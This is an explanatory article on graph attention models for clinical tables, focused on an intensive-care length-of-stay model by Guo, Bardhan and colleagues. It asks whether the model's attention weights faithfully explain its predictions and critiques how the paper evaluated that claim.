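# Graph attention models for clinical tables, and whether their attention weights explain predictions

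## How a patient record becomes a graph with attention weights

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. A graph attention model is a neural network that learns how much information each node in a graph should take from each of its neighbours. These learned shares are called attention weights. Computer scientists first used these models on data that already form a network, such as papers that cite one another. More recently, several groups have applied them to hospital records, with each variable of a patient, such as age, a diagnosis or blood pressure, as a node. Some of these groups call their models intrinsically interpretable and show clinicians the weights as the reasons for a prediction.

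Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions, and it is easy to confuse three separate questions. A weight may describe what the model does, describe how variables depend on one another in real patients, or look believable to a clinician. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### From columns to nodes

A patient's graph starts from one row of a table. *Beyond Feature Importance* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses records of US stroke admissions, which have a typical mix of columns. These include age in years, yes-or-no flags for hypertension and diabetes, the patient's score on the NIH Stroke Scale (a neurological examination scored from 0 to 42), a four-level severity grade, and a flag for surgical removal of the clot. A 70 in the age column and a 1 in the hypertension column are not comparable, so a network has to turn each into a vector (a list of numbers)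 of the same length before it can pass information between them.

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, give a simple recipe. For a numerical column $j$ with value $x_j$, the network learns two vectors, $W_j$ and $b_j$, and computes

$$T_j = b_j + x_j W_j .$$

For a categorical column it learns one vector for each category and looks up the one for the patient's category $c$:

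$$T_j = b_j + W_{j,c} .$$

Patients aged 50 and 80 therefore get age vectors at different points on the same straight line, while "hypertension" and "no hypertension" get two vectors that can be unrelated. The network learns all of these vectors together with its other parameters.

Clinical models often need more than this, because some variables are series of measurements. In *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, Guo, Bardhan and colleagues (2024) use 47 types of variable to predict how long patients stay in intensive care, and turn each type into a vector of 64 numbers. Seven are administrative, 18 are diagnosis groups, eight are vital signs and 14 describe medication. Each vital sign is a series of 24 two-hour averages from the first two days, with −1 for missing readings. A small recurrent network (an LSTM, which processes a series step by step) condenses the series into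 one vector. For medication, Guo and colleagues first compress each day's doses in 178 drug categories into seven weighted mixtures.

Each vector then becomes a node, so the meaning of a node's label depends on how its vector was made. The node "heart rate" stands for two days of readings. A medication node stands for a blend of many drugs, and Guo and colleagues named the blend afterwards.

### Feature graphs and patient graphs

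A graph also needs edges, which a clinical table does not contain. In a feature graph, which represents a single patient and has one node per variable, the usual solution is to connect every node to every other node. The graph of Guo and colleagues has 47 nodes and 47 × 47 = 2,209 directed edges, and the stroke model of Xu and colleagues has 73 variables and 5,329 edges. Both counts include an edge from each node to itself, which lets the node keep some of its own information.

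A patient graph has one node per patient, and its edges link patients who resemble each other or share something. Li, Tsai and colleagues (2024) survey both patient graphs and feature graphs in *Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data Learning*. They justify patient graphs on the grounds that patients with similar clinical data are more likely to have similar diseases, so a model can represent one patient better by drawing on others. The model classifies a node in a patient graph, whereas with feature graphs it classifies a whole graph, because each graph represents one patient.

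The same data can form different kinds of graph. *Edges are all you need*, a study of sepsis and blood counts, links each blood count to its nearest neighbours in sex, age, haemoglobin and several other values, so an edge can join measurements from different people. It also builds separate graphs from the successive blood counts of a single patient. GRAPE, a method described in *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints*, puts patients and variables into one graph as two kinds of node. It stores each observed value on the edge between a patient and a variable, and leaves out the edge when the value is missing.

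The same formula gives the attention weight on an edge from age to blood pressure in a feature graph and on an edge from one patient to another, but the two weights mean very different things.

### Message passing

Networks on graphs share a common scheme, message passing. Write $h_i$ for the current vector of node $i$. One layer of the network replaces it with

$$h_i' = \phi\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} \psi(h_i, h_j)\Big),$$

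where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. The function $\psi$ builds a message from each neighbour, the sum combines the messages, and $\phi$ merges the result with what the node already had. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets out these steps and notes that the sum could equally be a mean or a maximum, as long as the order of the neighbours makes no difference. That condition suits tables, where nobody would want a prediction to change because someone moved the diabetes column.

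Each layer passes on what the previous one gathered, so information travels further with several layers. In a fully connected feature graph, one layer is enough for every variable to receive information from every other.

### The attention layer

The simplest networks of this kind give all neighbours equal weight. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the network learn the weights instead. Their model, usually shortened to GAT, begins with a score for each edge from a source node $j$ to a destination node $i$:

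$$e_{ji} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j\big).$$

The matrix $W$ and the vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ are learned and are the same for every edge. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, here to a fifth of their size. A softmax then converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1 over everything coming into node $i$:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(e_{ji})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ki})}.$$

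This $\alpha_{ji}$ is the edge attention. The new vector of the node is the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, passed through a further nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ji} W h_j\Big).$$

Veličković and colleagues found that training was more stable when a layer ran several such calculations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own $W$ and its own scores. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. An edge in a model with four heads, like that of Guo and colleagues, therefore has four attention weights, and anyone who wants to show a single number for the edge has to combine them.

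Veličković and colleagues first applied graph attention to graphs whose edges were given, and their network computed scores only along those edges. They note that letting every node attend to every other would drop all structural information. In a fully connected feature graph, nodes do attend to all others, so any structure a clinician later sees in a picture of the graph comes from the learned weights. Veličković and colleagues claimed only that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

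Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that within one GAT head, every destination node ranks the sources in the same order, which matters when reading a picture of the attention weights. For a given destination, the score adds the same number to every source's $a_2^\top W h_j$, and LeakyReLU and the softmax preserve the order.

In an invented example with only three source variables, the source terms are 1.5 for severity, 0.5 for age and −0.5 for diabetes. At a destination whose own term is 0, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.1, which give attention shares of 64, 23 and 13 percent. At a destination whose own term is −2, the scores are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and the shares flatten to 40, 33 and 27 percent. Severity ranks first at both destinations and would rank first at every other node. Brody and colleagues call this static attention, because the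 destination can make the distribution sharper or flatter but cannot change the ranking. In a fully connected feature graph with a single head, a strong edge from severity to the stroke score is therefore not evidence of a special relation between the two, since severity has the largest share everywhere. Using several heads softens the restriction because each can have its own ranking, but within each head the ranking is still the same at every destination.

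Their remedy, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

$$e_{ji} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W_1 h_i + W_2 h_j\big).$$

In GATv2, LeakyReLU acts on each coordinate of the combined vector before $a$ reduces it to one number, so the highest-scoring source can differ from one destination to the next. To test whether this makes a practical difference, Brody and colleagues built a lookup task in which each query node has to find the one key node with the same letter and return its value. GAT with one head could not fit even the training examples, and with eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 solved the task completely with one head for up to 100 keys. They designed this artificial task to expose GAT's weakness, but GATv2 also did better than GAT on the 12 standard benchmarks they tried.

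Guo and colleagues print the GAT score in their paper. Xu and colleagues use GATv2.

### Transformers as graph attention models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute attention with a third score. Each node gets a query vector $W_Q h_i$ and a key vector $W_K h_j$, and the score is their dot product, scaled by the vector length $d$:

$$e_{ji} = \frac{(W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

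The softmax and the weighted sum follow as before. The ranking of sources can also vary with the destination here, although Brody and colleagues prove that this score is strictly less expressive than GATv2's.

Joshi compares graph attention networks with transformers and finds that their update equations differ only in the set of neighbours. A node in a graph attention network takes information from its neighbours in a given graph, while a token in a transformer (a word or other unit of the input) takes information from every token. A transformer is therefore a graph attention model on a fully connected graph. Sentences also require something that marks word order. Tables do not, because their columns have no order to mark and the learned vectors $b_j$ and $W_j$ already tell them apart.

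FT-Transformer, the table model of Gorishniy and colleagues, makes each column of a table row a token and applies attention among the tokens. The resulting attention map is a square matrix of weights with one row and one column per variable. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention map of such a model as an implicit graph and discusses it together with networks that build their feature graph explicitly.

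Ying, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?*, took the opposite route and adapted a transformer to real graphs such as molecules. Their model, Graphormer, adds two learned terms to the dot-product score:

$$e_{ji} = \frac{(W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)} + c_{ij}.$$

The first term, $b$, depends on the number of steps between the two nodes. The second depends on properties of the edges along the path, such as the type of a chemical bond. Of the five models that Xu and colleagues compare on the stroke data, two, Graphormer and GATv2, work on a fully connected feature graph. Any two different variables are one step apart in such a graph, so $b$ adds the same amount to each of their scores, and the softmax cancels any amount common to all scores. Only a node's edge to itself can get a different value. Without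 edge properties, Graphormer is therefore close to an ordinary transformer over the columns.

That makes one row in the paper's overview of methods puzzling, because Xu and colleagues list Graphormer and GATv2 as explaining with feature interactions and their transformer as explaining without them. If a transformer's tokens are the columns of the table, its attention layer has the same kind of pairwise weights, so the listed difference comes from what the researchers chose to read out of each model.

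### From many nodes to one patient

After the attention layers the model has one vector per variable and needs a single prediction. The step in between is the readout, or pooling. A plain sum or average would do. Guo and colleagues use attention again, and Xu and colleagues adopt their framework. A learned function $g$ gives each node a score, a softmax over all nodes turns the scores into shares, and the shares weight the sum:

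$$\beta_i = \frac{\exp\big(g(h_i')\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(g(h_k')\big)}, \qquad h_G = \sum_i \beta_i h_i'.$$

The vector $h_G$ summarises the patient, and a feed-forward network converts it into a probability. The share $\beta_i$ is the node attention, which both groups report as the importance of variable $i$. It applies to $h_i'$, the vector after message passing. By then, the node labelled "NIH Stroke Scale" combines information from all the variables, weighted by the edge attention.

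In the original Graphormer, Ying and colleagues add an artificial node linked to all the others and use its final vector to summarize the graph, instead of using such a pooling step. FT-Transformer likewise adds an extra token for the output.

### Terms for explanations and for accuracy

An intrinsic explanation uses quantities that the model computes to make its prediction, such as $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the trained model. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) count attention among the intrinsic methods, describing it as a set of coefficients that are never negative and sum to 1. They also warn that building such coefficients into a network does not guarantee that they are meaningful, because without further constraints, intermediate values may encode spurious correlations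 or depend on complicated combinations of variables.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. A chart that puts the stroke score at the top will look right to a neurologist whether or not the model relied on that score, so a clinician's approval is evidence of plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness.

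SHAP, the best-known post-hoc method in this field, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It adds the variables to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over the possible orders. Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk without a patient's age and severity grade, 14 percent with age alone, 20 percent with severity alone and 30 percent with both. Age raises the predicted risk by 4 points if added first and 10 if added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7. Severity raises it by 10 or 16 points, so its value is 13. The two values sum to the full rise of 20 points.

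The same numbers contain a feature interaction in the statistical sense, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Adding 4 and 10 points to the baseline would give 24 percent, but the model predicts 30. The extra 6 points belong to the pair, and SHAP splits them evenly, so readers cannot tell from the two values that an interaction exists. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, because effects that add up exactly in log-odds usually do not add up in percentage points. Guo and colleagues want to fill the gap that SHAP leaves. They argue that illness in intensive care often arises from combinations, and cite acute kidney injury, which affects up to a quarter of these patients. However, edge attention is by definition a share of incoming information, and the formula for $\alpha_{ji}$ does not compare a joint effect with the sum of two separate ones.

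Most of the clinical papers report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### The case for interpretable models

The clinical authors rely on an argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article "Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable ..." Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation is a simplified stand-in for the model. If it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere, and a doctor who relies on it can't know whether it is wrong for the patient at hand. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, since on tables with meaningful columns they often predict about as well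 as opaque ones.

Guo and colleagues cite Rudin and quote at length a 2022 article in which Petch and colleagues make a similar case to cardiologists, that they should use the interpretable model when accuracy does not differ meaningfully. Guo and colleagues then present graph attention as a way to meet this demand, arguing that intrinsic explanations "accurately reflect the prediction process with no approximation". This is true in that the weights are the actual numbers from the calculation, not a second model's estimates. But Rudin objects to explanations that fail to account for the output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may take part in the calculation without accounting for the output. Xu and colleagues, who also cite Rudin, concede that the interpretability of attention "remains debated".

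Explainable boosting machines fit Rudin's description more directly. They are additive models with a few pairwise terms, and for a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ they have the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $P$ is a short list of pairs. The algorithm learns each function from many small decision trees. Every $f_j$ is a curve that a clinician can look at, for instance risk against age, and every $f_{jk}$ is a two-dimensional map. For a given patient one reads off the values and adds them up, and the total is the model's output, with nothing left over.

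Guo and colleagues compare their model with one of these machines and object to how it handles interactions. The machine fits the single-variable curves first, then fits pairwise terms only to what those curves leave unexplained. They argue that this treats interactions as less important and limits how much they can contribute. The description is fair, but there is a reason for the limit. A pairwise term fitted to the remainder comes close to the statistical definition of an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that separate effects do not cover. A more serious restriction is that the machine has no terms for three or more variables acting together, which a neural network can represent.

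## Predicting length of stay in intensive care: the model of Guo and colleagues

Intensive care can use up to a third of a hospital's budget, and hospitals use length of stay to plan beds and staff. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach Using Graph Learning*, Guo, Bardhan and colleagues (2024) set out to predict length of stay with a model whose internal weights would also explain each prediction. Indranil Bardhan, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thought earlier researchers had concentrated on accuracy. "The prediction is good, but can you explain your prediction?" he asks in McCombs School of Business' *AI Can Open Up Beds in the ICU*. Xu and colleagues have since reused the design for stroke patients.

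### The patients and the outcome

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 intensive care admissions at an academic medical centre in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Guo and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay, because treatment during one stay can affect the length of the next. They also dropped stays of less than two days, since the model uses data from the first 48 hours. That left 22,243 stays.

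The model predicts whether a patient will be discharged within seven days. Guo and colleagues also tried to predict the number of days, but the average error exceeded five days, and they concede that such predictions lack practical relevance. About 29 percent of the patients stayed longer than a week. Predicting discharge within seven days for everyone would therefore be right about 71 percent of the time, which is the baseline for the accuracy figures below.

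The data include patients who died in the unit. Because the outcome depends only on the length of the stay, a patient who died on day four apparently counts as a short stay, just like one who recovered by then. A variable can therefore help predict a short stay because it is associated with either recovery or early death.

### From 47 inputs to one probability

The model turns the 47 types of variable into a probability in five steps.

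1. Projection layers, LSTMs for the eight vital signs and feed-forward layers for the rest, turn each type of variable into a vector.
2. Each vector becomes a node in a fully connected directed graph.
3. A GAT layer with four heads computes the edge attention $\alpha$ and updates every node's vector.
4. Attention pooling computes the node attention $\beta$ and combines the new vectors into one.
5. A feed-forward layer with a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, converts that vector into the probability of discharge within seven days.

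The graph in step 2 is the same for every patient, although Guo and colleagues describe the model as constructing one for each. Patients differ only in the vectors on the nodes and in the weights that steps 3 and 4 compute from those vectors. Clinicians see the weights as a picture in which larger nodes and thicker edges indicate greater importance.

The accepted manuscript of the paper, *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, defines the two kinds of importance as

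$$\text{FeatImp}_i = \beta_i, \qquad \text{InteractionImp}_{j,i} = \alpha_{ji}\,\beta_i .$$

The second formula is sensible because edge attention only compares edges that enter the same node, so an edge can have a large share at a node that has little weight in the pooling step. Suppose one edge supplies 90 percent of the information entering a node with a $\beta$ of 0.01, and another supplies 20 percent at a node with a $\beta$ of 0.5. Their interaction scores are 0.009 and 0.1, so the second edge ranks higher, as it should if the aim is to compare edges across the whole graph.

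Because the edge attention into each node sums to 1, the interaction scores have a fixed total:

$$\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,\beta_i = \sum_i \beta_i = 1 .$$

Guo and colleagues present the fixed total as a convenient property, but it limits what the scores can show about interactions. The scores sum to 1 for every patient, whatever the prediction, and would do so even if each variable affected length of stay separately. Of the 2,209 scores, 47 belong to edges from a node to itself, such as from age to age, so they don't describe an interaction between two variables. The scores are also directional, with one value from age to heart rate and another from heart rate to age, whereas a statistical interaction has no direction. The product also leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply and the classifier that follows.

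### Accuracy and speed

Guo and colleagues compared the graph model with five others over ten runs, training on 80 percent of the patients and testing on the rest in each run. The five included an ordinary deep network that they built themselves, an explainable boosting machine, and two models that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. To explain the deep network's predictions, they used two post-hoc methods that score pairs of variables. The Faith-Shapley Interaction Index extends SHAP from single variables to sets, and Integrated Hessians uses the gradients of the network's output.

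| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Time to explain one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.824 | 76.7% | 0.1 seconds |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.824 | 77.1% | 20 seconds (Faith-Shapley), 240 seconds (Integrated Hessians) |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.824 | 77.1% | 0.05 seconds |
| XGBoost | 0.810 | 76.2% | – |
| Random forest | 0.803 | 75.5% | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.729 | 73.2% | – |

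The first three models rank patients equally well, so using the graph neither improves nor reduces accuracy. On these figures, the argument for interpretable models that Guo and colleagues take from Petch and colleagues supports the boosting machine at least as well as the graph model. The case for the graph model therefore has to rest on better explanations.

The model produces its attention weights along with each prediction, while a post-hoc method has to run a new calculation for each patient. A doctor on a ward would notice the difference between a tenth of a second and four minutes. Guo and colleagues dropped Integrated Hessians from the later comparisons because it was too slow, which left Faith-Shapley as the only post-hoc method. Speed isn't evidence that the weights are faithful, though, because a network can produce uninformative weights just as quickly as informative ones.

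### One patient's graph

Guo and colleagues compare the explanations for a 46-year-old man admitted through the emergency department to the surgical intensive care unit. He stayed more than seven days, and all the models classified him correctly, but the boosting machine predicted a 34.2 percent probability of discharge within a week, compared with 4.6 percent for the deep network and 8.5 percent for the graph model.

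The boosting machine's largest term was the patient's respiratory diagnosis, with a value of about −0.32. Because the machine adds up log-odds, this term multiplies the odds of early discharge by about 0.73. The group describes this as a 27.3 percent fall in the likelihood, but it is a fall in the odds. The machine's 15 largest terms were all single variables. Faith-Shapley also ranked the respiratory diagnosis first, with a reduction of about 12 percentage points, and its largest interaction was only −0.007 percent.

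In the graph model, by contrast, the respiratory diagnosis received 71.81 percent of the node attention, and three incoming edges accounted for most of that. The edge from age and the edge from nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents each received 17.954 points, and the edge from analgesics and central nervous system agents received 15.629. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attention on the diagnosis depends on its interactions with age and medication. They consider the link with age medically sound, because lung function declines as people get older.

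The numbers suggest a less clinical explanation. A quarter of 71.81 is 17.95, so two of the three edges have an attention of almost exactly 0.25. The layer has four heads, and if the group averaged them, an edge would get exactly 0.25 when one head gave it all of its attention and the other three gave it none. Other combinations could also produce 0.25, but it would be odd for two edges to match to three decimals by accident. If this explanation is right, one head attended only to age, a second only to the nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents, and a third gave 87 percent of its attention to the analgesics.

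Brody and colleagues proved that attention in this kind of layer is static, so the head that ranked age first for the respiratory diagnosis must also have ranked age first for heart rate, glucose, marital status and every other node in this man's graph. The edge from age to the diagnosis would then be thick mainly because the diagnosis has a high $\beta$, and it would be poor evidence of a special relation between age and lungs.

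The medical justification is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because the score doesn't show whether age raised or lowered the prediction. The patient was 46, so if the model did use his age, it may have counted his relative youth in his favour. The same picture would fit either that explanation or the decline of ageing lungs.

### Which interactions the three methods found

Guo and colleagues then averaged the scores over patients. They report a high level of consistency between the methods on single variables. All three methods rank the respiratory diagnosis first, but they agree less on the variables below it. Heart rate is second for the graph model and missing from the other two top tens. Age is second for Faith-Shapley and third for the graph model, but missing from the boosting machine's top ten. Part of the difference arises because heart rate is one node in the graph, while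 the other two methods score each two-hour reading separately, so its importance can spread over 24 columns.

For pairs of variables, the leading five from each method have nothing in common:

| Rank | Graph model | Explainable boosting machine | Faith-Shapley on the deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents → heart rate | Metabolic and anti-infective agents × analgesics and central nervous system agents | Systolic × mean blood pressure |
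| 2 | Age → respiratory diagnosis | Age × elective admission | Mean blood pressure × government-subsidised insurance |
| 3 | Nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents → age | Oxygen level × number of vital-sign readings | Oxygen level × tumours |
| 4 | Body temperature → respiratory diagnosis | Cardiac surgery unit × genitourinary disease | Oxygen level × Eastern European ethnicity |
| 5 | Body temperature → age | Mean × diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen level × Filipino ethnicity |

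Only one pair appears in more than one of the full top-ten lists. Nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents with heart rate is first in the graph model's list and eighth in the boosting machine's, where the heart rate is from hours 20 to 22. None of the Faith-Shapley pairs appears in either of the other lists.

This is a reason not to treat any one list as a set of facts about intensive care patients. If the age–lung interaction were strong in the data, a boosting machine that searches for such pairs would probably find it too. The lists may still all be faithful, because each describes a different model, and models with equal accuracy can work differently.

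Guo and colleagues conclude instead that Faith-Shapley largely overlooks interactions, because its largest average interaction is 0.0002, compared with 0.0069 for the tenth most important single variable. They credit the graph model with giving interactions real weight. But the graph model's interaction scores always add up to the same total as its feature scores, so substantial interaction scores are guaranteed. The deep network may simply depend little on interactions, which would explain the small Faith-Shapley values equally well. The boosting machine's results also suggest that interactions matter little, since its strongest pair scores 0.04, compared with 0.57 for the respiratory diagnosis.

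In the group's defense, the 47 types of variable occupy 295 columns, which form more than 43,000 pairs. A joint effect of two vital signs could be split among 576 of those pairs and look negligible in each. Adding up the Faith-Shapley values for all the column pairs that correspond to each pair of nodes would have made a fairer comparison.

The ten edges in the graph model's own top ten start from only four variables (age, body temperature, and two of the medication mixtures). They end at only five, which are the five variables with the highest average node attention. Dividing an edge's average score by the average $\beta$ of its destination gives a rough estimate of its edge attention. For the edges from age, this estimate is 25 percent at the respiratory diagnosis, 24 percent at injuries and poisoning, and 25 percent at mental disorders, but only 15 percent at heart rate. One head that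 usually attends to age, whatever the destination, would produce such figures. Much of the list of "interactions" then follows from which sources receive the most attention from the heads and which nodes receive the most weight in the pooling.

### The claim that correctness is assured

Guo and colleagues evaluate their explanations with Co-12, a framework of twelve properties of a good explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) present it in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of 361 papers on explainable AI. The review calls faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", and evaluates them separately.

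Guo and colleagues argue that their explanations are correct but do not test this. They write that correctness is "inherently assured" because the explanations come directly from the prediction model. They make the same kind of argument for completeness, saying that explanations generated by the model itself give a complete view of how it decides.

The argument is right that attention weights have an advantage over post-hoc approximations. If the model used a weight of 0.25, the explanation contains 0.25, and running the same patient through the trained model again gives the same value. Anyone who worries mainly about approximation error has a good reason to prefer attention weights.

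But this only guarantees that the weights are reported accurately. The clinician is also told that the weights measure importance, which is the researchers' interpretation. Guo and colleagues write of the product $\alpha_{ji}\beta_i$ that "we interpret this value as the importance of the interaction". That interpretation can be mistaken even when the number is exact. If exactness were enough, any number inside the network would count as a correct explanation. For example, the seventeenth of the 64 numbers that summarise the patient takes part in the prediction as directly as $\beta$ does, but it would not be shown to a doctor as a reason.

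Nauta and colleagues found the same reasoning in some of the 312 papers they reviewed, which introduced explanation methods but skipped evaluation because the architecture was supposedly interpretable already. In response, they cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who suggest holding intrinsic methods to the same standards as post-hoc ones. The tests they list include one for explanations built into a model, such as attention, in which researchers shuffle or randomise the weights inside the trained model and check whether its output changes. In another, single deletion, researchers remove one variable at a time and check whether the change in output is proportional to the variable's importance score.

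Other researchers have applied the same standard. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explainable time-series classification, also uses the Co-12 properties and assesses correctness with randomisation checks and deletion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that inspecting attention weights cannot establish causality unless someone also intervenes on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats scores as faithful only if they predict the observed effects of interventions within a set tolerance, and only if the interventions are of a kind that the model's training covered.

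Both conditions are easy to apply to the 46-year-old patient. One would switch off his respiratory diagnosis and each of his other variables in turn, recording the new probability of discharge each time. If a $\beta$ of 71.81 percent means what it appears to mean, switching off the respiratory diagnosis should change the probability far more than switching off any other variable. The second condition causes little trouble, because about half the patients in the data have no respiratory diagnosis, so that input was often off during training. Some of the altered records would still be unusual, for instance if the man's other readings are rare in patients with healthy lungs.

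### Removing a diagnosis

Guo and colleagues tested how the graph changes when a diagnosis is removed from a patient's record. They used the diagnosis group that ranked most important in the model, respiratory disease, and the one that ranked least important, diseases of the blood-forming organs. For every patient who had both, they computed the graph with the original record, without the blood diagnosis, and without the respiratory diagnosis. Removing the blood diagnosis barely changed the averaged graph, but removing the respiratory diagnosis changed it drastically, and age became the most important node.

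However, Guo and colleagues report how the explanation changed but not how the prediction changed. The experiment shows that the attention weights respond to the input, as any quantity computed from the input would be expected to, but not whether they track what drives the output. The same runs must also have produced new probabilities, so Guo and colleagues could have compared the two changes without further computation.

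The result was also likely from the start. Node attention sums to 1, so if the node with the largest share loses it, the others must gain, whereas a node with almost no share has little to lose. The result was not quite certain, because removing one diagnosis also changes the vectors on all the other nodes, but a model with uninformative attention weights could easily have produced it too.

The group cites this experiment as evidence for consistency, continuity and contrastivity, three other Co-12 properties. Assessing continuity also requires the missing predictions. Nauta and colleagues define it to mean that small input changes that barely affect the model's response should not greatly change the explanation. If removing the respiratory diagnosis hardly altered the probabilities, the drastic change in the graph would be a failure of continuity, but if it altered them a great deal, the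 result would be some evidence of faithfulness. Without the probabilities, the experiment supports neither conclusion, though it is still the closest the paper comes to a test of faithfulness.

### Separating long stays from short ones

Two further tests compare the scores with patients' actual outcomes. In the first, Guo and colleagues used t-SNE, a technique that places patients with similar numbers close together on a flat map. They made one map from the scores of the top variables and another from the scores of the top variables and top interactions. They measured how well each map separated patients who left within seven days from those who did not, using an index that runs from 0 for no separation to 1.

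In the example they plot, with 30 variables and 30 interactions, adding the interactions raised the index from 0.097 to 0.171. This gain of 0.074 is larger than usual. *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* also reports average gains over ten runs for six settings, which range from 0.029 to 0.052 and are all statistically significant. Adding Faith-Shapley interactions made practically no difference, and adding the boosting machine's interactions significantly reduced the separation in two settings.

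The test has a reasonable purpose, because most existing methods for evaluating explanations deal with single variables or with artificial data whose structure is known, and the group needed a method for interactions in real records. But the index measures how much information the scores carry about the outcome, and scores can carry this information without explaining the model. They are computed from the patient's record, so they may just repeat some of the information in it. A comparison with 30 arbitrarily chosen edges would have shown whether the top interactions are more informative than others.

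The test can also penalise a faithful explanation. The boosting machine's pairwise terms are exact parts of its output, so if the model depends only slightly on interactions, its pairwise scores should be small and add little to the map. It would then score poorly on the index because its explanation is accurate. The graph model's significant gains are therefore evidence that its edge scores vary with length of stay, which is a finding about the data.

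The group found the same kind of variation in individual edges. The model tended to put more attention on the edge between age and respiratory disease for patients who stayed more than a week, and more on the edge between age and mental disorders for patients with shorter stays.

### Adding the interactions to a logistic regression

The second test uses logistic regression instead of the graph model. Guo and colleagues fitted two regressions to the outcome, one with the ten variables that have the highest node attention and one that also included the ten leading interactions. Adding the interactions raised McFadden's R-squared, a measure of fit that is 0 for a model with no useful predictors, from 0.218 to 0.228. It also lowered the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms and is better when lower, from 22,156 to 22,069. The probability of such an improvement by chance was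 below $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$.

This test comes closer than any other in the paper to the statistical meaning of an interaction, because the first regression already contains the separate effects and the second adds the pairs. The gain from adding them is small. With more than 22,000 patients, even a slight improvement in fit can be highly significant, and the group reports no comparison with ten other pairs, such as those from the boosting machine. The test supports the claim that at least some of these variables have joint effects in real patients, beyond what a simple regression on the separate variables can capture. It doesn't show whether the graph model uses those joint effects, because the regression would have given the same result if the ten pairs had come from a textbook.

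### Matching the medical literature

To assess coherence, Guo and colleagues looked for clinical research supporting each of the ten leading interactions and found a reference for every one. For example, the edge from nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents to heart rate is supported by evidence that short courses of corticosteroids can slow the heart, and the edge from analgesics to respiratory disease by evidence that opioids can depress breathing.

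Several of the matches are loose. The study cited for body temperature and respiratory disease used rats. The one for age and heart rate is about heart rate variability, while the model receives two-hour averages. The node for "nutritional and anti-inflammatory agents" combines many drug categories, so evidence about corticosteroids applies to only part of it.

Two of the ten edges point to age, one from body temperature and one from a medication mixture. Neither can affect a patient's age, and the supporting studies describe the opposite direction, in which normal temperature and the side effects of corticosteroids vary with age. In message passing, an arrow into age means only that the model updated the age node with information from another node. But comparing the edges with clinical studies encourages readers to misread the arrow as an influence in the patient.

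The matching is fairly weak evidence of plausibility, because medicine has published something about most pairs of common variables. The group did not look for references for the boosting machine's pairs or for random ones. A clinician who finds such explanations convincing may also be worse off than one with no explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case. The stakes in a hospital are similar. In *New Study Reveals AI’s Transformative Impact on ICU Care*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Bardhan expects "clear, evidence-based explanations" of length of stay to help doctors prioritise care.

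### Six physicians

Finally, Guo and colleagues surveyed six intensive care physicians in central Texas. The physicians rated five statements about how age and various diagnoses affect length of stay, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two statements described patients in general, and three described an individual patient.

The physicians tended to disagree with the general statements, whose average ratings were below 3 ("neither agree nor disagree"). The statement about the individual patient's age and respiratory diagnosis averaged 3.33, and the two that added skin problems and mental disorders received similar ratings. Guo and colleagues describe this as general agreement with the patient-level explanations. But with six physicians, an average of 3.33 could come from two choosing "agree" and four staying neutral.

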